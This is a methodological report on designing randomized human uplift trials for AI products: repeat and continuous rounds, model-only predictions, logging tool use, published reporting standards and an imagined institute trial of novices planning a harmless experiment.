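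Companies already stagger feature launches, which one interviewee considers an inexpensive and underused source of evidence. If server capacity determines who gets a feature first, the early and late groups should be similar, and researchers can compare them without recruiting anyone. The method requires the company's cooperation and is poorly suited to studying misuse, because nobody can measure ordinary customers' success at a harmful task. Launches staggered by country are less useful, because people in Boston and London differ in more than their access to ChatGPT's features.

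### Repeating the trial

In a post for METR, Righetti proposes about two trials a year, which would replace old results without requiring any trial to keep up with every release. At the laboratory trial's price, this would cost $3.8 million a year, and preparing for one round would overlap with the next unless preparation became much faster.

Repeating a trial is much better at showing large changes than gradual ones. If one round finds that 24% of people succeed with AI and the true figure has risen to 30% six months later, two rounds with 109 people per arm have only about a 17% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting it reliably would take about 860 people in the AI arm of each round.

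A rise between rounds would also be hard to explain. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed noted that in six months the world will probably have changed and participants will know AI better. The new round can separate these changes from product improvements by including an arm with the previous round's configuration. If that arm does better than it did six months earlier, the people or the web have changed. If the arm with the new configuration does better than the one with the old, the product has improved. This requires access to the old version, which is another reason to ask providers for guarantees.

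The task should be equally difficult in every round. Reusing the same task is simplest, but participants may post it online, where a model with web search can find it. Practitioners want a shared library of tasks for each field, which would spread the work of writing and testing new versions.

### Recruiting without a break

In a footnote, the METR post suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when evidence is constantly needed. New people keep joining, and researchers observe their performance as companies release new models. Medicine has a similar design, the platform trial, in which researchers can add or drop treatments while recruitment continues.

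The simplest continuous trial randomly assigns each newcomer to the control group or the newest configuration, which stays fixed throughout their participation. The team can report results as each group finishes, and it keeps the same laboratory, procedures and trained staff. The post's claim that adding another model costs little once participants are in place applies here only to the software, because each new configuration still needs enough people. In 2026, free ChatGPT's default model changed every two to three months. With 218 people for each new model, a continuous trial would need roughly 850 to 1,250 people a year to follow that one product.

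Pooling control participants over a year would reduce recruitment somewhat but would distort the comparison if the web changed. In the invented example, the control rate rises from 10% to 13% when search summaries appear. A new model's uplift ratio would be about 2.1 against a pooled control rate of 11.5%, but 1.85 against controls who joined at the same time. It is safer to compare each group with the controls who joined in the same weeks.

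Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If six models in a year made no difference and researchers tested each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent effect would be about 26%. A stricter threshold reduces this risk but requires even more participants, so a continuous trial seems worthwhile only if somebody will act on each result as it arrives.

### Carrying a result over with model-only runs

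Testing a model without human participants is cheap, and researchers can repeat the test for every combination of tools. But it is hard to tell from the scores how much the model would help users.

The formula for delegated work gives one way to estimate how a new tool would change a trial's result. In the example used to introduce it, people spoil 10% of the agent's correct results and repair 20% of its failures, so an agent that succeeds 30% of the time alone gives participants a 41% success rate. If a new tool doubles the agent's own rate to 60%, the formula predicts that participants will succeed $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 62\%$ of the time, compared with the 82% that doubling their earlier rate would give. If the remaining errors are harder to spot and people repair only 10% of them, the prediction is 58%.

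The prediction relies on the spoiling and repair rates staying about the same, which is least likely when a new tool changes how people work. It also fails if the AI can't do the whole task. Model-only runs can show that code execution improves the design of a bench experiment, but not how many novices will carry out the experiment.

Researchers can test the method by publishing a prediction for the next human trial before they run it. If the predictions are repeatedly close, model-only runs can provide somewhat reliable estimates between trials. If not, only a human trial can show what a new tool does. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggest using AI agents as stand-ins for participants in pilot studies, to find badly designed tasks and unintended shortcuts before recruiting anyone.

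### What to record

No trial design can show what the tools contributed unless researchers know which tools participants had and which they used. Software that runs the tool loop can record most of this automatically.

| Record | What to store | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The time, the tool, the request, the result and any error | Whether the model failed with a tool or never called it |
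| Pages fetched | The address, the date and a copy of the text | What information the model had, and whether it found leaked answers |
| Code run | The program, its output and the versions of any packages | Whether a check caught a mistake before the participant acted on it |
| Quotas | Each limit, and each time a participant reached one | Whether low use was a choice |
| Feature changes | The date and time, what changed and who got it | Which results belong to which configuration |
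| Use by participants | The share of people and of tasks with at least one use of each tool | The gap between having a tool and using it |

A model may call a search tool without being asked, so the log for the last row should separate the participant's requests from calls the model makes on its own.

Records of tool use also allow a better estimate of how tools affect the people who use them. If half of the tool-enabled arm never uses the tools and is unaffected by having access, the other half must gain 16 points on average to produce the arm's 8-point gain. This holds even if users and non-users differ in skill, because random assignment gives the chat-only arm a similar share of people who would have used the tools. Comparing users directly with non-users is valid only if the two groups are equally skilled.

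*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this kind of estimate as a check on the main analysis, which should still group all participants by the arm they were assigned to. It suggests defining compliance before the trial, for example as using the assigned AI on more than 80% of tasks. A threshold like that works for a general assistant but not for an optional tool such as deep research, because using it may be a mistake on many tasks.

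Software logs don't cover everything. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends that observers record which medium people used to reach the AI and what they asked, without guessing what they were thinking. It also recommends dividing a protocol into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. This could show, for example, that search helped with preparation but no tool helped with growing the cells. It also yields data on the later stages, which few novices would otherwise reach.

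### What published standards ask for

No published standard specifies which tools an AI arm should have, though following several of them would show readers which tools were chosen. None of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is about tool access, but the paper recommends giving both arms the same interface, with the AI features disabled for the control group. This is easy when a trial adds a search button to a chat window, but nearly impossible when it compares a browser with an agent. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

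*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a reporting standard for benchmarks on chemical and biological risk, developed with input from 23 experts. A developer that follows it reports the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and how the testers got the best performance out of the model. For human comparison groups, the developer reports at least how long people had and what resources they could use, such as the internet or biological design software. Five of the ten misuse trials would have been easier to classify if their reports had described the AI arm in this much detail. A developer following the standard also forecasts how much the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as techniques and tools get better. Model-only runs with different tools could supply this forecast.

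The standard's advice on human uplift studies is in an appendix, and is only preliminary.

Paskov and colleagues collected proposals from practitioners and do not present them as rules. The practitioners want each study to report the technology or workflow that the AI displaces, and they suggest releasing sensitive details only to selected reviewers. One complained that model cards often omit whether participants had a day or a week. The practitioners also suggest letting control participants admit after the trial, without penalty, that they used AI.

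The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (2025) comes closest to a rule on tools, since its safety and security chapter calls for the tool access in an evaluation to match the model's expected use. A chat-only test would fall short for a model that most customers use with search and code execution. For a trial on misuse, expected use is a minimum, because an attacker may use tools that most customers ignore.

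### One imagined trial

Suppose a government institute wants to know how much the AI products now on sale help people without laboratory training to plan a harmless experiment. Participants work at a computer for one eight-hour day, and experts who don't know which arm each participant was in mark each plan as pass or fail. The institute will use the result to decide whether AI companies need stronger safeguards.

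The control group uses the web with AI features blocked, because the trial is meant to measure the effect of AI as a whole, rather than of one more release. Blocking these features also gives a steadier baseline for later rounds. Participants work in supervised rooms on the institute's computers, and at the end they can report any prohibited AI use without penalty.

The AI arm gets search, file upload, code execution and an agent, since a determined attacker could buy all of them. The institute tests several products on the task without human participants and chooses the strongest. The agent works in a sandbox and can read the web but not post to it, which reduces the security risk that led OpenAI to withhold tools. All participants take the same short course on using AI before randomisation, so training doesn't differ between the arms.

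The main comparison has two arms, because the institute's decision depends on what the whole product adds. It uses the 0.5% threshold, since the result may set a precedent. At the success rates in the invented example, the trial needs 185 people per arm. If a tenth of participants drop out and count as failures, it needs about 210 per arm, or 420 in total. The institute leaves out a chat-only arm because making it large enough to isolate the tools' effect would more than triple the trial's size.

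The institute estimates **the tools' contribution** on a second day, when the AI arm answers ten short planning questions with tools turned on for a random five. About 190 people return, more than three times the 55 in the earlier calculation, which allows for the tools helping some people more than others. The short questions come last so that practice on them can't affect the main result. They may not represent a full day's planning, so the institute treats this estimate as secondary.

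The AI version stays fixed for the three weeks of testing. If the developer withdraws it, the institute moves everyone to the replacement on the same day and reports the two periods separately. The main task cannot use a crossover design, because nobody could plan the same experiment afresh after seeing the AI's plan.

The institute will run the next round in six months, with new participants and an extra arm that uses the old configuration. Until then, it tests each major release on the task without human participants and enters the scores in the formula for delegated work. If participants' predicted success rises by more than 10 points, it starts the next round early.

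The report uses the template sentence from the guidelines, which would read as follows if the success rates came out as assumed: "Among adults without laboratory training, assignment to this product and version, with search, file upload, code execution and an agent, raised the share who wrote a passing plan by 12.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 19.4), compared with the web without AI features, over one eight-hour day. Claims about other products, later versions or work at a bench require additional evidence."
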